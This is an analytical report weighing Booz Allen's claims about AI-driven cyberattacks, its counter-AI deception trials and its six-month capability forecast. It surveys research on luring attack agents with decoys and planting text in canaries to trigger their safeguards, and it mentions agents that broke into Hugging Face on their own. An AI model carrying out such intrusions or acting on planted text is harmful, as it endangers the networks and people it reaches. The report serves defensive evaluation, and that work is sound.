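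### What attackers mostly use AI for

For evidence on more ordinary attackers, the best source is the study in which Guru and colleagues mapped a year of malicious use of Claude. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of their owners wanted help with preparing an attack or avoiding detection, and few used Claude to move through a network:

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
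|---|---|
| Developing attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening or disabling defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Attacks on Active Directory, the system at the centre of Booz Allen's test, were also rare in the data, although they are common in real intrusions. These attackers therefore did not typically use AI for the activity that Booz Allen measured with the KCAS. Perhaps the models were not yet good enough at it, or the attackers already had other tools that worked.

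Anthropic scored every account on how much risk its use of AI posed, and the share with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, and it ends before the company announced Claude Mythos in April.

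The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in its harness, the software that let Claude link the stages of an attack. This supports Booz Allen's view that the software around a model can matter a great deal. It also means an attacker does not need an unusual range of skills to become much more dangerous.

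*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper by Jiwon Lim for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". It was written after the announcement of Mythos but before the events of July and August. Lim argues that the more urgent problem is AI making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and easier. She cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries using AI rose by 89 percent from 2024 to 2025, and notes that most of these attacks relied on existing methods.

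Lim considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more representative than the espionage campaign. One capable person directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and improve attacks quickly. She thinks groups with moderate skills and resources gain the most from such help, because they know enough to check an AI's work but previously lacked the staff to operate at this scale.

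The later cases weaken the claim that autonomous attacks are aspirational. They include the attacks on Taiwan and a case described in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), in which a criminal seeking money, not a state, ran a system of several agents that compromised thousands of logins. But both cases support Lim's other point, that attackers rely heavily on stolen or poorly protected logins. She cites a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that identity weaknesses played a material part in almost 90 percent of the intrusions it investigated.

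Sanabria doubts that most criminals need new flaws, and Chen Burshan, the chief executive of Skyhawk Security, holds a similar view. He told SC Media after the Taiwan attacks that attackers "don't need zero-days to cause serious damage", since known techniques and compromised accounts can be enough. The agents that entered Hugging Face did use unknown flaws, but they also relied on logins that people had left exposed. Booz Allen's test with a stolen login may therefore be the more realistic of its two network tests for most organisations.

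None of this evidence shows how common autonomous intrusions are. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the operators used its model, and Dream learned about the attacks on Taiwan from files it found online. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, could study another autonomous attacker because the agent accidentally exposed its files. More careful attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware would be much harder to find, and their victims might not realise an AI was involved.

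## What does the 95 percent reduction in attacker success rest on?

Counter-AI is a recent form of defensive deception, in which defenders plant false information for an intruder to find. Sant-Miller traces the practice to 1986, when Clifford Stoll discovered an intruder in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's computers and used a directory of fake defence documents to keep the intruder connected. In the late 1990s the Honeynet Project formalised the use of honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do.

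A decoy can also serve as an alarm. If the accountancy firm sets up a server that does no work, or an account that belongs to nobody, its staff have no reason to access either, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Security specialists call a fake login planted for this purpose a canary.

An AI agent chooses each command based on what it has read so far, and nearly everything it reads about a network comes from computers the defender controls. Human intruders depend on the same computers, but Sant-Miller argues that defenders can exploit an agent's tendency to weigh what it has read and quickly move on. An agent that tries a decoy password within a second of finding it reveals itself sooner than a cautious person would.

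### From decoys to playbooks

Booz Allen's *Vellox Labs Guile*, the sales page for the company's counter-AI product, lists four functions:

- Lure: a false login, file or service draws the agent away from real systems.
- Track: the defenders lead the agent from one piece of bait to the next and learn how it works.
- Burn: the agent spends time and tokens on a path that leads nowhere.
- Block: once the agent has revealed itself, the organisation's existing security tools shut it out.

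Sant-Miller lists "control" instead of "block", meaning that defenders get the agent to mistake decoys for the organisation's critical systems, so that it steals worthless data. He treats blocking as a step defenders take after a trap has worked. The difference matters for the 95 percent figure because blocking an intruder is an ordinary security measure that does not depend on deception.

Sant-Miller also writes that "a network full of random traps isn't a defense". A playbook specifies where each trap goes, what behaviour it should provoke, which signals matter and what happens when an attacker touches it. At the accountancy firm, a false login on the receptionist's computer might lead to a decoy server, where the defenders could watch the intruder for a while. A trap beside the clients' tax records would disconnect the intruder's computer immediately. Software monitors the traps and triggers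 these responses.

Playbooks need upkeep. The UK's NCSC has run its own trials of deception, though not specifically against AI, and found that the tools need constant adjustment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results from the trials and a warning that deception could give organisations a false sense of security.

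### Booz Allen's trials

Booz Allen tested counter-AI against AI systems set up to act as a red team, a group that attacks a network to test it. The systems combined several models with several harnesses, some proprietary, some from the models' developers and some open-source. Each system had two hours. Booz Allen counted an attack as successful if it achieved its goal of total access, compromise or exfiltration (taking data out of the network).

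Booz Allen compared the attackers' success without deception to their success against a range of defences. Success fell as the defences progressed from simple decoys to coordinated playbooks with automatic responses, and the strongest configuration cut it by more than 95 percent. Techniques meant to disrupt the models' reasoning affected more than two-thirds of the attackers' decisions. In what Sant-Miller calls "live-scenario testing", existing security tools contained an attacker within seconds after it touched a trap.

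These attackers had harnesses, unlike the models in the separate Cyber Weapon Index tests, so a model's index score is weak evidence of how it would have done here.

Sant-Miller does not define an "affected" decision. The term could cover both an agent that followed a false lead for an hour and one that read a planted file and rightly ignored it, but only the first case would help the defender much.

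### How much does the percentage tell us?

The 95 percent is a relative reduction:

reduction = 1 − (success rate with deception ÷ success rate without it)

Booz Allen has not published the attackers' success rate without deception, which is the baseline for the 95 percent reduction. If that rate was 90 percent, the reduction brought it down to 4.5 percent. If it was 20 percent, the reduction brought it down to 1 percent, but the attackers would have failed 80 percent of the time even without deception.

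Booz Allen has not published the number of runs either. If, to use invented numbers, the attackers succeeded in all 20 runs without deception and in none of 20 with it, the reduction would be 100 percent. But an attacker with a true success rate of 14 percent would fail 20 times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the defence might still let through one attack in seven. Ruling out a success rate above 5 percent by the same standard would take 59 failures in a row. If attackers succeeded 20 percent of the time without deception, a 95 percent reduction would mean a success rate of 1 percent, and ruling out anything higher would take about 300 failures in a row.

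If the defence had stopped every attack, Booz Allen would probably have said so instead of reporting a reduction of "more than 95 percent". If at least one attack succeeded despite the deception, and Booz Allen ran equal numbers of attacks with and without it, more than 20 must have succeeded without it. That would make the trials larger than some of the academic studies, but this is only a guess.

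The 95 percent figure also comes from the strongest of several configurations. Part of the best result's lead is often luck, so retesting that configuration would usually give a somewhat lower figure. Customers may also choose a weaker configuration, for instance because they don't want software to disconnect important machines automatically.

According to a caption on the research page, the playbooks cut "attacker coverage" by more than 95 percent. The article and the press release use "attacker success" instead. Coverage might mean the share of the network that an attacker reached. An intruder who reached ten of the accountancy firm's 200 computers would then have 5 percent coverage, but could still have taken every tax record if one of the ten was the server that held them. The caption may just be carelessly worded, but the two measures could give very different figures.

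### The two-hour limit

Under the two-hour limit, an attacker that would have needed three hours counts as a failure. How much this matters depends on the network. AISI's fastest takeover of its Zero Energy range took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have made every attack on it fail, even without deception. Booz Allen's network must have been easier, because some attacks on it succeeded within two hours when there was no deception.

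The test network may have been much easier to take over. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes research for another of the company's products, in which an autonomous red team took over a whole domain in six minutes. On a network like that, deception would have to slow an attack twentyfold for it to reach the time limit, so delay alone is less likely to explain the result.

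The limit can also make deception look less effective than it is. In the same research, the defenders took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a commander's approval of a response. A decoy that stretched the attack from six minutes to an hour would have given them time to stop it, but a trial without defenders would still count the attack as a success. Booz Allen's broader claim is that counter-AI gives defenders more time, and takeover times with and without deception would have been better evidence for that than a success rate.

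### What other researchers have measured

Several research papers, most of them preprints, report similar experiments in more detail. The two newest are from November. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested a small model against a single mock service, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger attackers against dozens of web applications with real flaws. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), from October, tested eight attack agents against one web application. Of two earlier projects, *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also used web applications, while *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) used emulated networks of 20 to 50 machines, the setting closest to Booz Allen's.

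| Study | Attacker | Successes without deception | Successes with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi | Small open-weight model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
| Roh and colleagues, new tasks | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentTrap | Eight agents, each with two models | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
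| Wang and colleagues, AgentSnare | Four models, three tries at each task | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Singer and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

By Booz Allen's measure, the reduction is 17 percent for AgentTrap, 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 100 percent for the other five rows. A fall of more than 95 percent is therefore quite plausible, but the reductions vary too widely to assume the same figure for another attacker, network or set of decoys.

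The 100 percent reduction in the last row, from Singer and colleagues, is weak evidence because it rests on only two successes. The attacker succeeded in two of ten undefended runs and in none of ten runs against deception. If deception had made no difference, both successes would still have fallen in the undefended group about 24 percent of the time by chance. The attacker also failed all ten runs against each of two other deception strategies. Pooling the three strategies lowers the probability to about 6 percent, which is better evidence but still not strong. It is more telling that about 90 percent of the attacker's commands went to decoys.

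### Did the deception do the work?

Booz Allen's strongest configuration combined deception with tools that cut the attacker off. The baseline had no deception, and Sant-Miller does not mention whether those tools were active in it. If they weren't, the trials compared a configuration that had both defenses with one that had neither, and the tools that cut the attacker off might account for much of the 95 percent reduction.

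Ghifiardi's study is the only one in the table that separates the effect of deception from that of an ordinary repair. The mock service had a page that leaked a real access key, and the attacker used it to export protected records in all 20 runs. Ghifiardi then tried two defences. One removed the page, and the other replaced the real key with a false one and locked out anyone who used it. Both cut the thefts to zero, so deception prevented no more thefts than the ordinary repair did. However, deception also detected the attacker in 19 of 20 runs, when it used the false key and was locked out.

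These happen to match the invented numbers above. Ghifiardi warns that the true success rate could be as high as 16 percent, and the model was tiny by current standards. Still, the design answers a question that Booz Allen's published account leaves open. A company can't repair flaws it doesn't know about, but a false key might catch an intruder who exploits one.

Roh and colleagues tested a defense for that situation. An AI model reads an application's source code in advance and plans decoys for it. A program then watches each visitor. If a visitor uses a planted login, opens a decoy or attacks a spot the plan marked as risky, the program sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

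The attacks often still worked, but on the copy. ARTEX, an attack framework that shares its name with the tool in the New York Times report on breaches of US agencies, broke into the copy on 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The defence redirected the attacker without making it less dangerous, so it depended on detecting the attacker early. On the original tasks, the program typically identified ARTEX after six requests and 27 seconds, which makes Booz Allen's report of containment "within seconds" believable. But Roh and colleagues did not test simply blocking the attacker at that point, so they cannot say whether using the copy was any better.

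Automatic blocking can also lock out legitimate users. In one of Ghifiardi's exploratory runs, a legitimate AI agent that already held the correct key found the false one, used it instead and was locked out. The old assumption that only intruders touch decoys is less safe when an organisation's own staff use agents. Roh and colleagues' program never mistook their test visitor for an attacker in 117 runs, but the visitor was a simple program that followed links. Booz Allen has not published a false alarm rate.

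### Why decoys fail

Sant-Miller's claim that coordinated playbooks beat simple decoys has good support elsewhere. In the AgentSnare study, Wang and colleagues planted 13 fixed traps, and the attackers succeeded on 29 of 60 tasks, the same number as without the traps. The agents noticed the traps but ignored some as irrelevant to what they were trying at the time and dropped others after one or two checks. Two existing honeypots, which respond to an intruder's commands, reduced the successes to 19 and 13. The AgentSnare system generates new decoys as the agent explores and keeps them consistent with what the agent has already seen. With this system, no attack on a real target succeeded.

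Singer and colleagues found something similar with scripted attackers. Fixed decoys delayed the attackers, but usually only defences that reacted to them stopped them. On a network modelled on that of Equifax, the credit agency that hackers breached in 2017, one attacker achieved 86 percent of its goals against 10 honeypots and 50 false logins. With the same number of decoys and better monitoring of who touched them, it achieved 3 percent.

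Placement also matters. One set of decoys delayed an attacker by 49 percent when it explored the network, but by only about 2.5 percent when it already knew its way around. In one of Ghifiardi's early runs, the agent bypassed every decoy because a real key was within reach. Both results are relevant to Booz Allen's trials, since an attacker that starts with no knowledge of the network is the easiest to mislead.

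Adapting to the attacker isn't enough by itself to produce a reduction this large. AgentTrap also adjusts its responses during an attack, but the attackers' success rate fell only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. It placed its decoy beside a real flaw that agents exploited almost every time when there was no defense, so little kept them from trying the real flaw as well.

### Attackers that expect a trap

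Once products like Guile become common, attackers will tell their agents to watch for decoys. Sant-Miller does not say whether the agents in Booz Allen's trials were told to do this.

A warning about deception can greatly help an attacker recognise it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, cites tests of Rouxii, an attack agent designed to recognise deception. Rouxii correctly identified well-known honeypots 97 percent of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19 percent of the time when they did not. Wang and colleagues then ran Rouxii against AgentSnare. It broke into three of 15 applications without the defence and none with it. Decoys still accounted for 78 percent of its claims of success, compared with 97 percent for an unwarned agent. Because Rouxii succeeded only three times without the defence, the test is too small to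 establish that AgentSnare would stop a wary attacker.

Suspicion can also slow an attacker down. ai.rud.is (2026) describes a study by Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply cut their success. It also notes that another paper's results conflict with this. If Tracebit's finding holds up, organisations might gain by announcing that they use decoys. About 90 percent of them prefer not to, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the NCSC trials.

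Models differ in how often they mistake planted secrets for real ones. Roh and colleagues told every attacker to distrust convenient shortcuts, but ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still reported planted secrets as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it labelled something else a decoy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came eleventh in Booz Allen's September ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, and it was the only attacker in the study to get past the defence.

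The missing list of models therefore matters. On its sales page, Booz Allen describes them only as "best-in-class frontier models". If most of them were weaker than Claude Mythos, the 95 percent reduction might not hold against Mythos, the attacker readers are most likely to have in mind.

The techniques that disrupt a model's reasoning may also lose their effect quickly. Sant-Miller does not explain how Booz Allen's techniques work. Tracebit hides a short text in a canary to trigger the attacking model's own safeguards and make it stop. Tracebit's *New features context bomb canaries* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took full control in 93 percent of runs without the text and in none with it. SecurityBrief UK adds that results varied between models. This defence presumably does little against a model whose safeguards an attacker has removed, and *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly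 train models to resist planted instructions.

### What does wasted effort cost an attacker?

Booz Allen says Guile drives up an attacker's costs by "burning tokens without success". AISI reported prices of roughly $10 to $11 an hour for the Astra models, so holding an agent for two hours would cost its operator little more than $20. That might discourage a criminal who attacks thousands of companies at once, but it would hardly discourage a state that wants one ministry's files. The defender probably benefits more from the time the attacker loses than from the money.

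Defenders also spend resources on deception. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, propose judging deception by how much effort an attacker wastes for each unit of resources the defender spends. They have so far measured only the defender's spending, and cut the cost of an AI-run decoy by about 63 percent. Wang and colleagues estimate that generating AgentSnare's decoys with a leading commercial model would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per attack, a fee they avoid by running a small model themselves. These rough figures favour the defender, but nobody has yet measured the attacker's wasted effort and the defender's spending in the same experiment.

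### Guile and the case for outside tests

Guile is built on the method that Booz Allen tested, and its sales page presents the research findings as product claims of a "95%" reduction in attacker success and "70%" manipulation of attacker decisions. In an article, Sant-Miller attributes the results to the strongest configuration tested but does not state that it was the version of Guile on sale. The sales page also advertises that Guile stopped an AI attack on an unnamed Fortune 500 company, a claim that outsiders cannot check.

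Tracebit also released its technique as a product in the week it published the research. Similar results from two vendors are somewhat more persuasive than results from one, but both vendors had a reason to publish favourable figures and leave out trials that went badly.

To repeat Booz Allen's experiment, an outside team would need:

- the models and harnesses, and what their instructions said about decoys
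- the number of runs and successes for every configuration, including the baseline
- a description of the network and its ordinary defences
- the exact rules for "success", "coverage" and an "affected" decision
- runs well beyond two hours, to separate attackers that failed from attackers that were slow
- a comparison in which the same blocking tools respond to ordinary alerts, without any decoys.

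Booz Allen has a fair reason to keep its playbooks secret, since attackers could study them. But publishing most of this list would reveal nothing about the playbooks, and the company could let an independent laboratory test the rest in confidence. Ghifiardi has published the code and logs of the *Optional Traps* experiments. Roh and colleagues plan to release their deception plans and the result of each run, but not the attackers' working exploits. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where Singer and colleagues built Perry, are creating public leaderboards that match AI attackers against AI defences on realistic networks. Booz Allen could enter Guile in one.

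## How has the six-month forecast fared so far?

When Booz Allen made its forecast on 2 September 2026, Claude Mythos was the only one of 18 models that could reliably complete the kill chain. Booz Allen predicted that "most models will arrive at this capability within the next 6 months", which means by 2 March 2027. In the latest update of its index, on 28 October, it counted three of 30 models at that level. That is far from most, but less than a third of the period had passed.

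Booz Allen calls the forecast "our assessment" and gives no calculation. Near the end of the report, it describes the timing of the next threshold as uncertain, so the six months are probably a rough guess. A company is at risk as soon as an attacker has one capable model, whatever most other models can do, although OODA Loop's *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks* presents the six months as a deadline for companies.

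### What would count as "most models"?

The forecast could be about the models Booz Allen tested, the models that replace them, or all the models that exist in March.

CBINews, a Chinese trade publication, took the forecast to mean that most of the other 17 tested models would match Mythos. At least nine would have to do so, which is unlikely because models usually don't change after release. Kimi K3's files will be the same in March as they were in September, so its score on an unchanged test would differ only by chance. However, developers can improve the models they host without renaming them. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones twice as often as the previous version. A harness could also help an unchanged model, as Booz Allen reported for Claude Sonnet, but the index tests models without one.

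CBINews considered the forecast plausible because developers release new models quickly. This reasoning better supports the view that the forecast is about successors to the tested models. The September ranking included models from ten developers, so on that view, the newest models from at least six of them would have to complete the kill chain for the forecast to come true.

If the forecast is about the whole field, the obvious measure is the share of models in the index:

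| "Most models" means | Needed by 2 March | Reached by 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 models tested in September | 10 of 18 | 1 |
| The newest models from the ten original developers | 6 of 10 developers | 2 |
| All models in the index | 16 of 30 | 3 |

These counts assume that the three models at the threshold are Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index is a poor test of the whole field because it keeps old models while adding new ones. If none of the current 30 models improved, Booz Allen would have to add 25 that can all complete the kill chain before such models became a majority (28 of 55). Dropping the weakest entries would produce a majority sooner. A fairer measure might be whether at least six of the ten highest-ranked models can complete the kill chain, and presumably three already can.

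Readers also disagree about what the forecast requires of the models. Sanabria read it as saying that *all* models would do extremely well in both halves of the index. Booz Allen wrote "most", and its forecast is about completing the kill chain, so a model that found no software flaws could still count. At the start, four of the 18 models qualified if occasional success is enough, and one if success must be reliable.

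### From one model to three

A week after the forecast, GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos as the second model to reliably take over the network, according to Sanabria's reading of the 9 September update.

The October update added 12 models, including Kolibri-1, the first from Germany. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, taking full control of the network in every attempt in both tests. According to Booz Allen, it also set a new high for finding flaws in real software. Four of the top ten were new models, including GPT-6.1 Sol in fourth place and Ember-1 in fifth.

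Even so, at least ten of the 12 newcomers did not reach the threshold. Some may have been able to, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack, so the October results don't measure how far they would have got. Grok 4.7's developer, xAI, is one of the ten original developers, and its earlier model Grok-4.5 had already taken control of the network at least once. If more American developers restrict their models from attacking, the forecast could come true without the index showing it.

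The pace so far does not suggest that most of the index will qualify by March. That would take 13 more models in the four months after the October update, and the previous eight weeks added two. The forecast about successors is harder to judge, because four more developers could each release one strong model before the deadline. The October ranking excludes later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, though Astra would add another OpenAI model rather than another developer.

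### A Chinese model that runs locally

The largest change for the other developers was the arrival of GLM-5.3-Flash. Booz Allen reports that it raised the best Chinese KCAS from 47 to 70, while the best American score stayed at 86. This shrank the gap from 39 points to 16 in eight weeks. The model came seventh overall, and people can run it on their own computers.

GLM-5.3-Flash's KCAS of 70 is well above the 55 of Grok-4.5, which took over the network only some of the time. But Booz Allen has not published GLM-5.3-Flash's success rate, so the score does not establish that the model is close to taking over the network reliably. The result also comes from one unusually strong newcomer. GLM-5.3-Flash was the only Chinese model in the top ten in October, down from three in the original ranking.

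The first locally run model to cross the threshold may matter more to defenders than when most models cross it, because no provider could block its misuse. It might also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of its test networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, not per successful attack, and the cheapest model made the least progress.

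### How far behind are the open-weight models?

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag is counted from 2 September, when Booz Allen reported the Mythos result, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between early January and early April 2027. It could arrive sooner, because Anthropic had built Mythos before that date. The deadline of 2 March falls within the estimated range, so six months is a reasonable guess for the best open-weight model. It is a much riskier guess for most models, because AISI's estimate doesn't cover the weaker ones.

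AISI said its estimate might slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it had not tried to get the best possible performance from them. It also could not tell whether the models got stuck on its networks because they lacked a particular skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. A better harness might fix the planning problem fairly quickly.

Kimi K3 has since provided a further check on the forecast. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten in April, about three months before Kimi K3's release. The average number of steps completed suggests a longer lag of five months. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, almost the same as the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. By Kimi K3's release, the leading American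 models had reached an average of 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 only 11.

No model had completed the attack on the network before April, but by August at least five had done so at least once. Progress can therefore spread from one developer to several within months, as Booz Allen expects. But it can take months to get from completing an attack once to completing it every time. The most reliable of the models that UK AISI and CAISI mention succeeded in seven of ten attempts, on a small, undefended network.

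Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench. The leading models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did not manage this in any.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying reliable over a long operation and adapting after setbacks. The forecast is more likely to hold if developers can fix this with more training or better software, but a first success may be weak evidence of when a model will meet Booz Allen's standard.

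### How quickly are the leading models improving?

AISI also estimates the speed of progress from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It tests models on tasks of many lengths. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model itself may take more or less time than the expert.

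In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The growth over a period is:

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

A time horizon that doubles every eight months becomes 1.7 times as long in six months (2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7), and one that doubles every 4.7 months becomes 2.4 times as long (2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4). METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which would make the horizon 2.7 times as long.

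The estimates don't justify predicting that a model which gets as far as lateral movement in September will reach domain administrator control by March. The last stage might be no harder than the others, or ten times as hard. The estimates also describe the leading models, while the forecast depends on the ones behind them. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

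The trend itself is also uncertain. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what models can do, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of those six and did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of faster progress. AISI later reported on its blog that raising the limit on computing power also changes how fast the leading models seem to improve.

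### The test on industrial equipment

In October, Booz Allen published results from a different kind of target: operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that frontier models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. The models worked on unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

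Models went from a compromised point at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, mentions this time together with both the breach and the manipulation of equipment, but Townsend gives it only for reaching the control network. The 16 minutes also exclude the time an attacker would need to compromise the edge.

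Sixteen minutes still leaves people very little time to respond. The defenders in Booz Allen's six-minute takeover exercise needed 45 minutes to approve a response. The two exercises used different networks, but an industrial operator with a similar approval process would have approved a response almost half an hour after the models arrived.

The result suggests that leading models can use their skills outside office networks, as did Mythos Preview's earlier three successes in ten attempts on AISI's Cooling Tower. The perfect record in Booz Allen's test looks much stronger, but its scenarios may have been easier. The test covered frontier models, so it doesn't add to the count of weaker models that could complete the kill chain by March.

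### Four longer predictions

Booz Allen also made four predictions about the years ahead. The time frames are the company's, and the last column gives evidence that could be used to check each one:

| Prediction | Time frame | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled attacks become mainstream | Imminent | Share of investigated intrusions in which attackers used AI |
| Zero-days become available on demand | Within months | Cases in which an attacker's AI found and used an unknown flaw during an operation |
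| AI begins to shift the advantage back to defenders | 1 to 2 years | Success rates of attacks on defended networks, and time taken to stop them |
| Attacking models improve themselves | 2 to 3 years | Gains during an attack without help from a harness |

Booz Allen expects AI to reduce the cost and skill needed for sophisticated attacks enough for criminals to carry them out at scale. It describes mainstream attacks of this kind as "imminent" but gives no date, so the prediction has no deadline by which to judge it. Companies that investigate intrusions could track these attacks, but they would have to know when an attacker had used AI, and they would need a numerical threshold for "mainstream".

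Booz Allen's more specific prediction is that AI will find zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, and turn them into working attacks in the middle of an operation, with little human help. OpenAI's models had already used unknown flaws during the Hugging Face incident in July, so the question is how soon many attackers will have the same ability. As of 16 September, Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. A later increase would support the prediction only if investigators could show that AI had found the flaws.

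Booz Allen expects defenders to start regaining the advantage by September 2028. It reasons that AI's speed and ability to spot patterns help with finding flaws, detecting intruders and making repairs, and that defenders have detailed records of their own networks. It expects old systems and slow adoption to hold them back until then. This is plausible, but Booz Allen, which sells AI defences, promises the benefit to organisations that "embrace the shift". If an organisation adopted AI and still lost ground, one could say it had not embraced the shift enough. Comparing similar organisations with and without AI defences would be a better test.

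Much of a model's ability to adapt now comes from the software around it. Booz Allen expects that by September 2029 models will judge their own performance and refine their methods with less outside help, becoming more capable during an operation as well as between releases. A weak version of this has arguably already happened, since the two Astra models tested their own hypotheses and repaired their tools on AISI's Zero Energy network. In a stronger version, a model would keep what it had learned and do better in its next attack. Booz Allen does not specify which version it means, or predict whether defenders would still have the advantage once attackers' models could improve themselves.

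## What does the report ask governments and companies to do?

Booz Allen wants the United States to govern the frontier models within its reach, but argues that it "cannot regulate its way to cyber advantage" because attackers will still have foreign and open-weight models. Most of its advice therefore concerns the networks that attackers would target. It makes three recommendations:

1. Organisations should adopt counter-AI and automated defences now.
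2. Critical infrastructure, such as power and water, should face binding deadlines, set sector by sector, to prove that it can contain an AI-enabled intrusion.
3. The government should test American and foreign models together with their harnesses, and give vetted defenders controlled access to the most capable ones.

Booz Allen would be a likely contractor for much of this work. It already sells counter-AI and tests models, and its *America's Cyber Strategy Into Action* advertises more than 30 years of support for national cyber missions. But the evidence for the recommendations varies, and some would make sense even if the index were badly flawed.

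### How much should defences do on their own?

The case for counter-AI depends on the trials behind the 95 percent figure, but the case for automation depends on the speed of attacks, which is documented outside the index tests. CyberScoop reported that an open-source AI tool popular with criminals had exploited thousands of network devices through a single flaw in under ten minutes. Defenders at the time typically had 15 days to repair a flaw that attackers were known to be using.

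In an earlier report, summarised by ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen proposed that organisations approve some responses in advance, such as isolating a compromised machine or revoking suspicious access. Software would then carry them out whenever activity crossed a set threshold. *The Offensive Frontier* adds that trusted AI agents should repair exposed flaws on internet-facing systems automatically. It calls for "appropriate human oversight" of these automated actions but does not define "appropriate".

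The right amount of automation depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and H the harm an intruder could do while the software waited for a person. Responding at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and waiting has an expected cost of pH, so an immediate response is better when:

p > F ÷ (F + H)

A water utility's software might suspect an intruder on a billing clerk's computer. If locking the computer by mistake would cost $1,000 in lost work, and waiting could allow $99,000 of damage, the software should lock it even if the alarm has only slightly more than a 1 percent chance of being genuine. But if disconnecting the pump controls by mistake would cause as much harm as the intruder, the software should disconnect them only if that chance is above 50 percent.

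Hackers recently shut down the control system for the water treatment plant and well in Braham, a Minnesota city of fewer than 2,000 people, and officials asked residents to conserve water until the system was restored hours later, according to Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*. A defence that wrongly disconnected the controls could have had the same effect, and an attacker who worked out its thresholds might even trigger it on purpose.

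Booz Allen reports that only 28 percent of the federal cyber and IT leaders in its Velocity Survey, the kind of people who would have to deploy these agents, were confident that AI agents could be deployed securely. Booz Allen (2026) ran the survey in April, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so confidence may have fallen since. The question was about AI agents in general, and the other 72 percent may include people who were unsure.

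Booz Allen uses the figure to show that security is lagging behind the adoption of AI. But the figure is also a reason not to give defensive agents more authority, since an agent that can repair or disconnect systems is itself a valuable target. Federal leaders are also worried about slow defences. In Booz Allen's *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed*, 79 percent of those surveyed were very or extremely concerned about adversaries using AI to accelerate attacks.

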